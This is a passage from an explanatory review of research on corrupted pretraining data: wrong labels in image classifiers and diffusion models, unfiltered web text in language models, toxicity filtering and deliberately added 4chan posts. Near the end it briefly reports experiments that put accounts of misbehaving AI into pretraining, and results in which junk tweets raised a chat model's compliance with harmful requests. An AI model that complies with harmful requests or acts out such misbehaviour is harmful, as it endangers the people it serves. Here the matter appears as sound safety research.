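| 30% | 73.11 | 68.12 | 26.53 | 38.57 |

All four columns show results getting worse as noise increases. On new tasks, however, average accuracy rose as pretraining noise increased from 0% to 5% or 10%, and then fell. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this by linear probing, which means freezing each pretrained network and training only a linear classifier on its features, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image. They used 14 datasets, including flowers, cars, satellite images and tissue samples. These tests are called "in-distribution" because the test images resemble the ones the linear classifier trained on,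 though they needn't resemble the pretraining images.

The main out-of-distribution test used DomainNet, a collection of objects shown in photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. The linear classifier was trained on photographs or sketches and then tested on the other three styles. Its accuracy fell with every increase in pretraining label noise, starting at 5%. On held-out images in the style it was trained on, the same classifier did better with 5% noise than with none, so the different effects on in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy don't come from using different tasks for the two tests. For a developer who wants robustness to new kinds of image, the best noise level in these experiments was zero.

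### What the wrong labels did to the features

To explain the split, Chen, Wang and colleagues arranged the features of many test images in a table, with one row per image, and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each singular value gives the strength of the features along one direction. If p_i is σ_i divided by the sum of all the singular values, their two measures are

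singular value entropy (SVE) = −Σ p_i log p_i

largest singular value ratio (LSVR) = −log p₁.

SVE is high when many directions have similar strength. LSVR, despite its name, is high when the strongest direction has a small share of the total. For example, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an SVE of 0.94 and an LSVR of 0.36. The more even values 4, 2, 2 and 2 give an SVE of 1.33 and an LSVR of 0.92.

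As the share of wrong labels rose, the singular values became more even, which raised both measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the network uses extra directions to fit the wrong labels. When few labels are wrong, these directions also give a linear classifier more useful features, which helps on in-distribution tasks. As the share grows, they mostly encode the errors. The strongest direction encodes the features that transfer best between styles of image, so weakening it harms out-of-distribution accuracy even when few labels are wrong.

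The second half of this account fits the data more simply than the first, since LSVR rose steadily while out-of-distribution accuracy fell steadily. SVE also rose steadily, but in-distribution accuracy rose and then fell, so SVE can't predict where the optimum is. Both measures also respond to the same flattening, so it is hard to attribute the gain to one and the loss to the other.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the features directly. NMTune, a method from Chen, Wang and colleagues, passes the frozen features through a small two-layer network trained with three penalties. The first keeps the new features close to the old ones. The second discourages redundancy, which spreads the features over more directions. The third increases their largest singular value. The table gives ResNet-50's average in-distribution accuracy, in per cent, at three levels of pretraining noise.

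| Penalties | ImageNet labels: 0%, 5%, 10% | YFCC15M captions: 0%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.96, 73.97, 73.13 | 66.11, 66.19, 65.93 |
| Largest value only | 72.21, 73.49, 72.87 | 65.08, 65.24, 64.76 |
| Redundancy only | 74.41, 74.20, 73.98 | 66.51, 66.47, 66.12 |
| All three | 75.06, 74.87, 74.27 | 67.34, 67.44, 66.95 |

These results support the idea that mild label noise helps by spreading out the features. The ImageNet model trained with 5% label noise beat the clean one by 1.3 points when the penalty concentrated the features on one direction, but the clean models moved ahead when the penalty spread the features out. A user can therefore get the benefit from a clean model by adjusting its features after training.

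### How well the transfer gain holds up

The gain can be small. In the table, the 5% models with the two-layer network and no penalties led by only 0.01 and 0.08 points. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the in-distribution gain and the out-of-distribution loss were both largest under linear probing, smaller when the user trained small modules added inside the network, and smallest when the user retrained the whole network. The differences nearly disappeared for a fully retrained ResNet-50 but remained significant for ViT-B/16.

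They also used the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to locate and outline objects in photographs. One detection method had a mean average precision of 38.5 with clean pretraining, 38.6 with 5% or 10% noise, and 37.9 with 30%. The largest gain among the four methods they tried was from 32.2 to 32.7.

The ResNet-50 pretraining on ImageNet already included label smoothing, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and the model pretrained with 5% noise still did best in linear probing. The pattern also held in all four combinations of architecture and pretraining method, with datasets from about 1 million images to 27 million image-caption pairs. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall shape, but it could more plausibly explain the exact position of the peak. The results cover only one pretrained model per noise level, and the three seeds vary only the later training, so a gain of a few tenths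 of a point could come from differences between pretraining runs.

The "clean" baseline also contained wrong labels. If about 6% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues estimated for its validation set, then the model trained with 5% added errors saw nearly 11% wrong labels in total. The existing errors are also mostly confusions between similar classes, which may affect training differently from random errors. So the experiments measure the effect of adding random errors to a dataset that already has some, and the 5% counts only the added errors, so it isn't the best total error rate.

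Web captions also seem unlikely to have too few errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that training CLIP on 2 billion uncurated image-caption pairs only matched training it on 400 million carefully processed pairs. The two datasets differ in other ways besides their wrong captions, but the comparison doesn't suggest that developers should add wrong captions.

### Wrong labels and captions in image generators

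The effect looks larger in diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. In training, the developer adds random static to an image, and the network learns to predict that static from the resulting image and a condition, such as a class label or a caption. To generate an image, it starts from pure static and removes it in steps. Corruption here means a condition that doesn't match its image, not the added static, which is part of the method.

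Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, pretrained more than 50 image generators. They trained their main model, which had 400 million parameters, on either ImageNet-1K with class labels or CC3M (Conceptual Captions). They changed labels at random or swapped captions at rates of 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, then generated 50,000 images from each model.

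They scored the images mainly by FID. An existing image classifier converts every real and generated image into a list of features. If the features have mean m₁ and covariance S₁ for the real images, and m₂ and S₂ for the generated ones, then

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator therefore scores badly if its pictures look wrong on average, and also if they are too alike.

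As the share of corrupted examples rose, almost every measure improved and then worsened, with the benefits at shares of up to 7.5%. In one comparison on ImageNet, FID (lower is better) was 9.44 with clean labels and 8.44 with some wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training. The next table shows results for two ImageNet models over the course of training.

| Training steps | FID, clean labels | FID, 2.5% wrong labels |
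|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.48 | 77.94 |
| 25,000 | 52.02 | 51.59 |
| 50,000 | 20.88 | 21.16 |
| 75,000 | 14.49 | 13.08 |
| 100,000 | 12.66 | 12.24 |
| 125,000 | 10.44 | 9.25 |
| 150,000 | 10.12 | 8.98 |

Chen, Han and colleagues describe the benefit as starting very early, but models trained with and without wrong labels alternated in the lead until 50,000 steps, and the benefit became consistent only from 75,000. A late gain would be expected if wrong labels limit memorisation. The share of generated images that closely resembled a training image also fell when the data contained wrong labels. But FID was still dropping at 150,000 steps, so the gap might narrow in a longer run.

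The result held for two other kinds of diffusion model, for wrong labels confined to a subset of related classes, and for captions that GPT-4 had rewritten to be inaccurate. It also held after further training that taught the generators to follow outlines or segmentation maps.

It may seem odd that wrong labels don't simply lead to wrong pictures. At a dose of 7.5%, a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw the wrong class 7.5% of the time. These generators used a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

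prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional), with s > 1.

Guidance pushes the picture towards whatever is specific to the requested class, so it can suppress the occasional image that strays from that class. It also complicates the comparison, because wrong labels bring the conditional prediction closer to the unconditional one, and the best value of s may then depend on the fraction of wrong labels. Chen, Han and colleagues therefore tested values of s from 1.5 to 10, and the models trained on slightly corrupted data still had better combinations of FID and the other scores.

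FID has a more serious weakness here, because it compares two collections of images without checking whether each image shows what was requested. It hardly changed for Peng and Jin's generators, even though wrong labels made most of the images miss the requested class. Chen, Han and colleagues used many other measures for their ImageNet models, but none directly checks an image against the requested class. For their caption models, they used the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its caption, and it also improved at low levels of corruption. The evidence that a little corruption doesn't make models worse at following the prompt is therefore stronger for captions than for class labels.

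As with ImageNet, the "clean" caption data already had errors. If *ReCon*'s estimate of 3% to 20% is right, swapping another 7.5% of the captions would bring the total to roughly 10% to 26%.

### The Gaussian-mixture argument

Chen, Han and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified linear generator whose output they could calculate exactly. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with true mean μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. They corrupt a label by adding Gaussian noise of scale γ to its embedding, the vector that represents the label inside the network.

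Suppose that n training examples from a class have sample mean m and sample covariance S. With clean labels, the trained generator draws from a Gaussian with exactly that mean and covariance, and so reproduces every accident of the sample. With noisy embeddings, it draws from a Gaussian with

mean m/(1 + γ²) and covariance S + [γ²/(1 + γ²)]|m|² I,

where I is the identity matrix. The noise pulls the centre of the cloud towards zero and widens the cloud equally in all directions.

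A wider cloud has higher entropy, which measures how varied the output is. If λ_i are the variances of the sample along its main directions, the entropy rises by

½ Σ log(1 + γ²|m|² / [(1 + γ²)λ_i]).

For small γ, each of the d terms is roughly proportional to γ², so the gain is of order γ²d. More variety doesn't necessarily mean better images, since pure static is also highly varied. The second theorem therefore uses the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the output and the true distribution. For two Gaussians, this distance has the same formula as FID. If γ is no larger than order 1/√n, the noise reduces the expected distance by at least order γ²d/n.

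Part of this gain is the shrinkage familiar from linear regression. The expected squared error in the class mean works out as

(γ⁴|μ|² + d/n)/(1 + γ²)²,

which is the ridge curve with γ² in place of λ. For the mean alone, the best γ² is d/(n|μ|²), and more noise than that starts to undo the gain. The rest comes from the widening, because a finite sample tends to understate how varied its class is.

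The argument implies that the benefit should fade as datasets grow. At the largest noise the theorem covers, γ² is of order 1/n, so the guaranteed gain is of order d/n². Doubling the number of images per class would cut that gain to a quarter. Chen, Han and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to study larger datasets, where a developer would most need to know whether the gain persists.

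The simplified generator also differs from the real ones in important ways. It receives a slightly blurred label on every example, whereas a mislabelled dataset has a few labels that are completely wrong. The entropy theorem assumes that the sample covers all d dimensions, which is impossible for the ImageNet models because their network represents an image as 12,288 numbers and each class has only about 1,300 images. The theory reasonably explains why some blurring of the condition might help, but it can't determine the best fraction of wrong labels.

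### Perturbing the condition instead of the data

The argument applies more directly to conditional embedding perturbation, a method that Chen, Han and colleagues derived from it. The method keeps every label correct and adds a small random vector to the label's or caption's embedding each time an example is used. The researchers compared it with several alternatives on ImageNet. The inception score in the last column is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many classes.

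| Change to training | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44 | 138 |
| Dropout | 8.67 | 146 |
| Label smoothing | 8.49 | 146 |
| Fixed wrong labels | 8.44 | 140 |
| Wrong labels redrawn during training | 8.13 | 143 |
| Fixed embedding perturbation | 7.94 | 154 |
| Fresh uniform perturbation | 7.00 | 171 |
| Fresh Gaussian perturbation | 6.91 | 181 |

Label smoothing gave almost the same FID as fixed wrong labels, so a developer could have had that benefit without corrupting any data. Dropout, the other standard regulariser in the table, randomly switches off parts of a vector during training. Fresh errors worked better than fixed ones for both labels and embeddings, which fits the idea that a network can memorise a fixed error. The table gives one value per method and no spread between seeds, so the smallest gaps mean little. The 2.5-point gain from fresh perturbation is harder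 to attribute to chance, especially as FID also improved in the three other generators tested. It fell from 6.76 to 5.51 in a transformer trained on ImageNet, from 19.85 to 17.93 in the main model trained on captions, and from 23.59 to 22.91 in a fast generator trained to imitate Stable Diffusion.

Wrong labels and captions didn't always make the generated images more varied, although the theory predicts that they would. In the main caption model, recall, which measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers, fell from 0.42 to 0.41 or 0.39. The comparison also tests each regulariser separately, so it doesn't show whether wrong labels would further help a developer who already uses label smoothing or embedding perturbation.

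### Later work on video and copying

Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on video in *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation*. Three of them had also worked on the image study, so this isn't an independent replication. They trained a text-to-video model on 2 million captioned clips from WebVid-2M and added noise to the caption embeddings at six intensities. The table gives FVD, a version of FID for video, on held-out WebVid clips and on UCF-101, a set of human-action clips not used in training.

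| Intensity | WebVid, Gaussian | WebVid, uniform | UCF-101, Gaussian | UCF-101, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 520 | 502 | 502 |
| 0.025 | 507 | 522 | 675 | 652 |
| 0.05 | 573 | 443 | 659 | 600 |
| 0.075 | 442 | 574 | 648 | 742 |
| 0.10 | 418 | 445 | 615 | 607 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 525 | 672 | 643 |
| 0.20 | 452 | 455 | 677 | 643 |

Gaussian noise helped at five of the six intensities on WebVid, but both kinds of noise did harm at all six on UCF-101. This resembles the split that Chen, Wang and colleagues found in classifiers, but the resemblance may be misleading, because Gaussian noise also helped at several intensities on two other video collections that the model hadn't trained on. Maduabuchi and colleagues point instead to the fact that those two collections have rich captions, while UCF-101 has only class labels.

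These figures also don't show which intensity is best. The second column goes from 443 to 574 and back to 445 at neighbouring settings, and these changes are larger than most of the gains over no noise. Maduabuchi and colleagues also designed noise that follows the structure of the captions. One version scales the noise by how much a caption differs from the others in its batch. It cut FVD on WebVid from 520 to 360 at an intensity of 0.075, but raised it on UCF-101 from 502 to 926 at 0.15. Two of their results for a second version are identical to two decimal places on two different test collections, which looks like a copying error.

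Another reason to perturb captions is to stop a generator from reproducing its training images, since very specific captions encourage copying. *FPAN* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings of caption tokens for this purpose. As the noise intensity rose, image quality fell, then improved, then fell again, rather than following an inverted U.

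## Junk text in language-model pretraining

Developers usually discard most web text before they pretrain a language model. Experiments support this for small models and short training runs, but a large model that trains for long enough on a limited supply of text can do better with the junk left in. The best fraction of junk therefore depends on the model's size, the length of training and the supply of clean text. Most of these experiments measured how well a model predicts text. The one that also measured safety fed junk to finished models and found that the junk harmed them.

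### How developers filter web text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules remove pages that look broken or repetitive, and stricter pipelines then keep only the pages a classifier rates highly. The low-rated examples in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) are largely templated listings, boilerplate and fragments of advertisements.

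Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how the classifier works. A developer picks a small reference set of good documents and trains the classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier would give a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. The developer then keeps the top-scoring fraction of pages.

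Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it removes | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages with many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier doesn't rate as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus pages that fail similar rules | 13% |
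| DCLM-Baseline | All of the above, plus duplicates and pages with low quality scores | 2.1% |

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which version of the sample gives the best model when computing power is no obstacle. For a dataset D, they defined the best achievable loss as

L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training length N, of the loss after training on D.

To estimate it, they trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many different lengths of time, repeating the data as needed. They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. They scored each model by its average loss on three collections of English text. Two of these were educational, so the test didn't obviously favor the unfiltered sample.

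Small models did best on filtered text. The 15-million-parameter model was still improving after 100 billion tokens, but the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

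This is an addition design, because if the text that RefinedWeb keeps counts as clean, the unfiltered sample contains all of that text plus enough junk to make up 87% of the total. The clean text is about 87 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeats it about 126 times, compared with 16 times for the full sample. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 14 million tokens, which the same run would repeat nearly 800 times. The filtered models may have done worse mainly because they had too little fresh text.

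Mohri and colleagues tested whether a shortage of text explained the strictest filter's worse results by training on 100 million tokens that passed it, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. This makes extreme scarcity a less likely explanation, but the unfiltered sample had almost seven times as much text.

### Adding scrambled text

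To see how bad the extra text could be, Mohri and colleagues added artificial junk to the unfiltered sample. The junk consisted of random strings, built from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters, and shuffled web pages from outside the sample. The largest addition was eight times the size of the original sample, so the added junk made up 89% of the combined text.

The smallest model did worse with any amount of either kind of junk text, but the gap closed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every shuffled dataset except the largest outperformed the one trained on the original sample after about 11 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expected the model trained on the largest dataset to do so eventually, since its loss was still falling at 100 billion tokens.

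The gain from shuffled pages isn't good evidence that noise itself helps, because the pages were new to the model and even shuffled text keeps some information. It doesn't keep information about how a document begins, however. When Mohri and colleagues scored only the first token of each document, a model trained with twice as much shuffled text as original text lost its advantage. At that point, the model has no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled.

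Random strings carry almost no information about English, so they are a better test of pure noise. Large models trained with them performed about as well as models trained without them. Performance improved when the added strings equalled 20% of the original data, or 17% of the total. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings either acted as a regulariser or happened to resemble real text, with words of similar length separated by spaces. If they acted as a regulariser, developers may be able to get the same benefit without junk text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies one such method, which hides random input tokens during training when text is scarce.

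Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also found a high tolerance for random text. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added at doses of 1%, 5% and 20%. Loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% at the 5% dose and about 1% at the 20% dose. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given random tokens saw less clean text, which accounted for part of the rise. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained equally long on clean text.

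Their explanation is that random text is almost impossible to predict, so a model gains little by adapting to it, and training should sacrifice little accuracy on real text. The argument assumes that clean and random text never share an opening, so the model can always tell them apart. It doesn't cover random tokens inside real documents, which Zhang and colleagues found could make training break down.

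A model can do worse on other tasks even if its loss changes little. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a classifier on its features for four text-classification tasks. They also tested a second kind of noise, with random tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary, at a dose of 5%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
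|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% uniform | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% uniform | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% uniform | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% narrow band | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Narrow-band noise raised the loss less than uniform noise, but it lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by about 1.4 points. That drop disappeared with the small neural network, so the features probably still contained the useful information in a form that a linear classifier couldn't extract. Uniform noise barely changed accuracy at any dose.

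The models trained with random tokens also had lower loss than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. Ru and colleagues take this as a hint that noise can improve robustness to unfamiliar text. Chen, Wang and colleagues found the opposite for wrong labels in image pretraining, where out-of-distribution accuracy fell at every noise level. Unlike wrong labels, random tokens don't attach a false answer to a real input.

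### Why a large model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a linear model that has to learn several tasks at once. Each task i appears in a fraction p_i of the examples and has its own kind of input, which never overlaps with the others. The correct output is a simple linear function of the input plus random error ξ. The model is a matrix of rank r, which limits how many independent patterns it can store. With unlimited data, its lowest possible error is

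σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + E|ξ|²,

where the values σ² measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The model stores the r strongest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose there is one useful task and one junk task, with equally strong signals and outputs in unrelated directions. Each σ² is then proportional to how often its task appears. A model of rank 1 learns only the more frequent task, so it learns the useful task if junk makes up 30% of the data and the junk task if junk makes up 70%, with a threshold at 50%. A model of rank 2 has no threshold because it learns both tasks perfectly at any mix of the two.

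The model shows how junk can become harmless, but not why it would help. It also requires the inputs to be separable, which is true of random strings but not of fluent false text.

For false text, Mohri and colleagues used a second model, in which the prediction for a question is a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the correct answer. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the correct examples and a fraction f of the incorrect ones, the loss falls by

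−log(P + (1 − P)·f/t).

Filtering therefore helps whenever f is smaller than t, that is, when it removes a larger share of the incorrect examples than of the correct ones. The gain is small if most of the text is already correct. A filter that keeps every correct example and half of the incorrect ones reduces the loss by 0.29 when P is 50%, but by only 0.025 when P is 95%. A very strict filter can do harm by discarding nearly all the correct examples, which makes t tiny.

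Mohri and colleagues estimated how much web text is false by searching Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and having a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting documents was even higher in the other three subjects. The search covered subjects with rare keywords, so the results may not generalize to topics that attract more misinformation, such as politics or diets.

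### The best filter changes with scale

Models need much more training before junk text helps when the supply of text is larger. With a model of 1 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues found that the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. A 15-fold increase in text required about 150 times as much training. With a model of 80 million parameters, the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb at the smallest sample size but never at the largest.

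They then extrapolated to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample. They estimated the compute at the crossing point in two ways, given that training takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens floating-point operations (FLOPs). One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the data. Both put the crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. This agreement is only weakly reassuring because the estimates imply very different models. The first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the crawl, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes.

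Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found the same trend without repeating any text. They ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens. The top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³. They summarised the trend as

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

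where C is the compute in FLOPs. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, far sooner than Mohri and colleagues predict. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the curve may bend as it nears 100%, and their starting text had already been through some filtering. The trend was also much weaker when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer. Size may therefore matter more than training length.

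Repeating clean text can delay the point at which junk becomes worthwhile. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The smaller, cleaner dataset did better at every compute budget they tested, provided they increased weight decay to suit the repetition. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where small, high-quality datasets still produced gains after seven passes.

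These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who repeated both datasets until the filtered one yielded little further improvement. Fang and colleagues themselves expect the larger dataset to work better once data is much scarcer than compute. A developer with plenty of unused clean text has little reason to add junk, even for a large model. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) injected noise at several levels and found that moderate corruption did little damage, but that higher-quality data allowed a substantially smaller model to reach the same loss.

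### Useful text among the discards

Training on unfiltered data can work better than training on filtered data because junk helps, or because the filter also removed good text. The filters that Mohri and colleagues tested clearly removed some good text. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, and much of that was presumably ordinary writing in other languages. The stop-word rule also rejects a well-written page in Spanish. Such text is junk only to a developer who wants only English, and a model may still learn facts or general patterns of language from it.

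More direct evidence comes from *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), which divided a web corpus into 200 quality levels and searched the levels just below the top one for pages with lasting value, such as tutorials and scientific explanations. Models trained on the best selection from levels 191 to 199 beat models trained on the unfiltered top level by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. They also beat models trained on unselected text from levels 191 to 199, by 12.1% on reasoning and 9.5% on coding. If junk had caused the improvement, removing more of it should have made the models worse. A better filter can therefore give developers some of the benefit they would otherwise get by not filtering.

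The apparent value of discarded text also depends on the test. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected by increasingly strict filters, with enough text in each case to avoid repetition. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most reference sets, however, loss on the reference documents first fell and then rose, and the strictest filters sometimes gave a higher loss than no filter.

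The difference comes from the scoring formula, which gives a page a high score if it resembles the reference set and is unlike ordinary web text. Strict filtering therefore keeps text like the most distinctive reference documents and drops text like the more ordinary ones. The distinctive documents happened to be closer to the exam questions. With the same models and data, a developer would filter heavily to do well on exam questions but keep more of the crawl to predict the whole reference set.

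### Junk tweets for a finished model

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished chat models on posts from Twitter/X, then repeated a short round of instruction tuning. Each training set had about 1.22 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The study used a replacement design, so every increase in junk removed better posts.

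The experiments used two definitions of junk. The first was based on engagement, with short, popular posts as junk and long posts that nobody had liked or shared as controls. The second was based on quality, with a language model separating junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, from thoughtful or informative posts. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Reasoning is accuracy on harder school science questions with step-by-step answers, and long context is the ability to find and combine information in a long text. Risk measures compliance with harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

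| Junk dose | Reasoning: engagement, quality | Long context: engagement, quality | Risk: engagement, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1, 76.6 | 89.7, 93.8 | 68.0, 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2, 77.6 | 89.7, 93.4 | 68.6, 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3, 77.3 | 80.0, 93.0 | 89.0, 89.6 |
| 80% | 64.1, 77.6 | 79.0, 92.9 | 90.6, 89.8 |
| 100% | 57.2, 67.7 | 71.0, 86.2 | 88.8, 84.4 |

Reasoning worsened with each increase in engagement junk, and more steeply at high doses. Risk looks more like a threshold effect, since it jumped between 20% and 50% and changed little after that. With quality junk, reasoning stayed level up to 80% and fell only when no good posts remained. The one-point gain at 20% is too small to count as an optimum between the extremes without repeated seeds. Xing and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 20%, so they could have missed a small benefit in that range.

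Some of the damage came from further training of any kind. The original model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 61.4 on risk. After training on ordinary web text with no tweets, its reasoning score fell to 66.6 and its risk score rose to 75.2. Junk made both worse, but about half of the drop in reasoning from the original model also occurred with ordinary text.

Post length explains part of the remaining harm. In nearly all the failed reasoning answers, the model had skipped some or all of the reasoning, plausibly because it was trained on very short posts. When Xing and colleagues separated the engagement measure into length and popularity, short posts raised risk by 28.6 points and popular posts by 6.4. Popularity harmed reasoning more than shortness did (16.6 points against 10.0). The harm also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Replacing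 all the control posts with engagement junk lowered the long-context score by 18.7 points at the standard rate and by 4.3 points at a tenth of that rate.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the model trained on 100% engagement junk with ten times as much instruction tuning and, separately, with more pretraining on clean text. The best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning.

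These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues because the experiments used different training setups. Mohri and colleagues kept all the clean text, added junk from the start of training, and trained large models until they had learned most of what they could from the data. In the tweet experiments, junk replaced better text and was nearly the last thing the model trained on. A model can learn to predict junk without getting worse at predicting good prose, but recent training on short posts can still make a chat model more likely to give short answers.

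The tweet experiments are more relevant to safety, but they mainly concern developers who update a finished model with new web text. Mohri and colleagues did not post-train their models or measure how they responded to harmful requests, so their results don't show whether junk that lowers the loss in pretraining also leaves the finished model equally safe.

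## Toxic text and accounts of misaligned AI in pretraining

Toxic text makes a language model more toxic immediately after pretraining. In one small experiment, it also made the model easier to detoxify, with the best results at fractions of 10% to 15%. A larger experiment with accounts of misbehaving AI found a similar reversal at a single fraction of about 1%. Neither result establishes the best fraction. In a third experiment, rewriting harmful text to add context made a model safer than either keeping the text or deleting it.

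### What toxicity filters take away

Developers usually find toxic text with a classifier. The studies below mostly use Perspective API, which was trained on comments from online forums. It scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to be toxic, meaning insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported that removing high-scoring pages from C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, made a language model less toxic, and stricter filters tended to reduce its toxicity further.

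Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much this filtering reduces models' performance. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a given toxicity threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and, separately, to answer questions. The table gives changes from the unfiltered model, in per cent.

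| Documents removed | Data left | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. Neither outcome was best at an intermediate level of filtering, so a developer who wants polite output would choose the strictest filter, while one building a comment moderation tool would choose the inverse filter.

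The strictest toxicity filter also removed 39% of the data, which could have caused some of the harm. But a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised toxicity identification by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7%. Since losing data doesn't always hurt performance, the missing toxic text is a likelier cause of the drop in identification. The comparison isn't exact, because the quality filter removed lower-quality text than the toxicity filter did. The quality filter also raised toxic output by about 10%. Toxicity and low quality are different faults, and books, for example, scored high on both quality and profanity.

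The toxic share of a corpus depends heavily on how researchers measure it. About 24% of the C4 data that Longpre and colleagues used came from documents with a toxicity score above 0.5. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found that only 4.14% of samples scored above 0.5 in a mixed corpus that included books, code and scientific papers. The study kept those samples and labelled the training text with its toxicity, so that users could later ask the model for non-toxic text.

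### Adding toxic posts on purpose

Li and colleagues asked whether the trade-off changes if the developer detoxifies the model after pretraining. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models with different seeds at each share. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which implies a highest share of about 22%, so the stated shares may be slightly too high.

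They expect a benefit because of how networks seem to store concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, and a language model appears to represent many more features than that. Some directions therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

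Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

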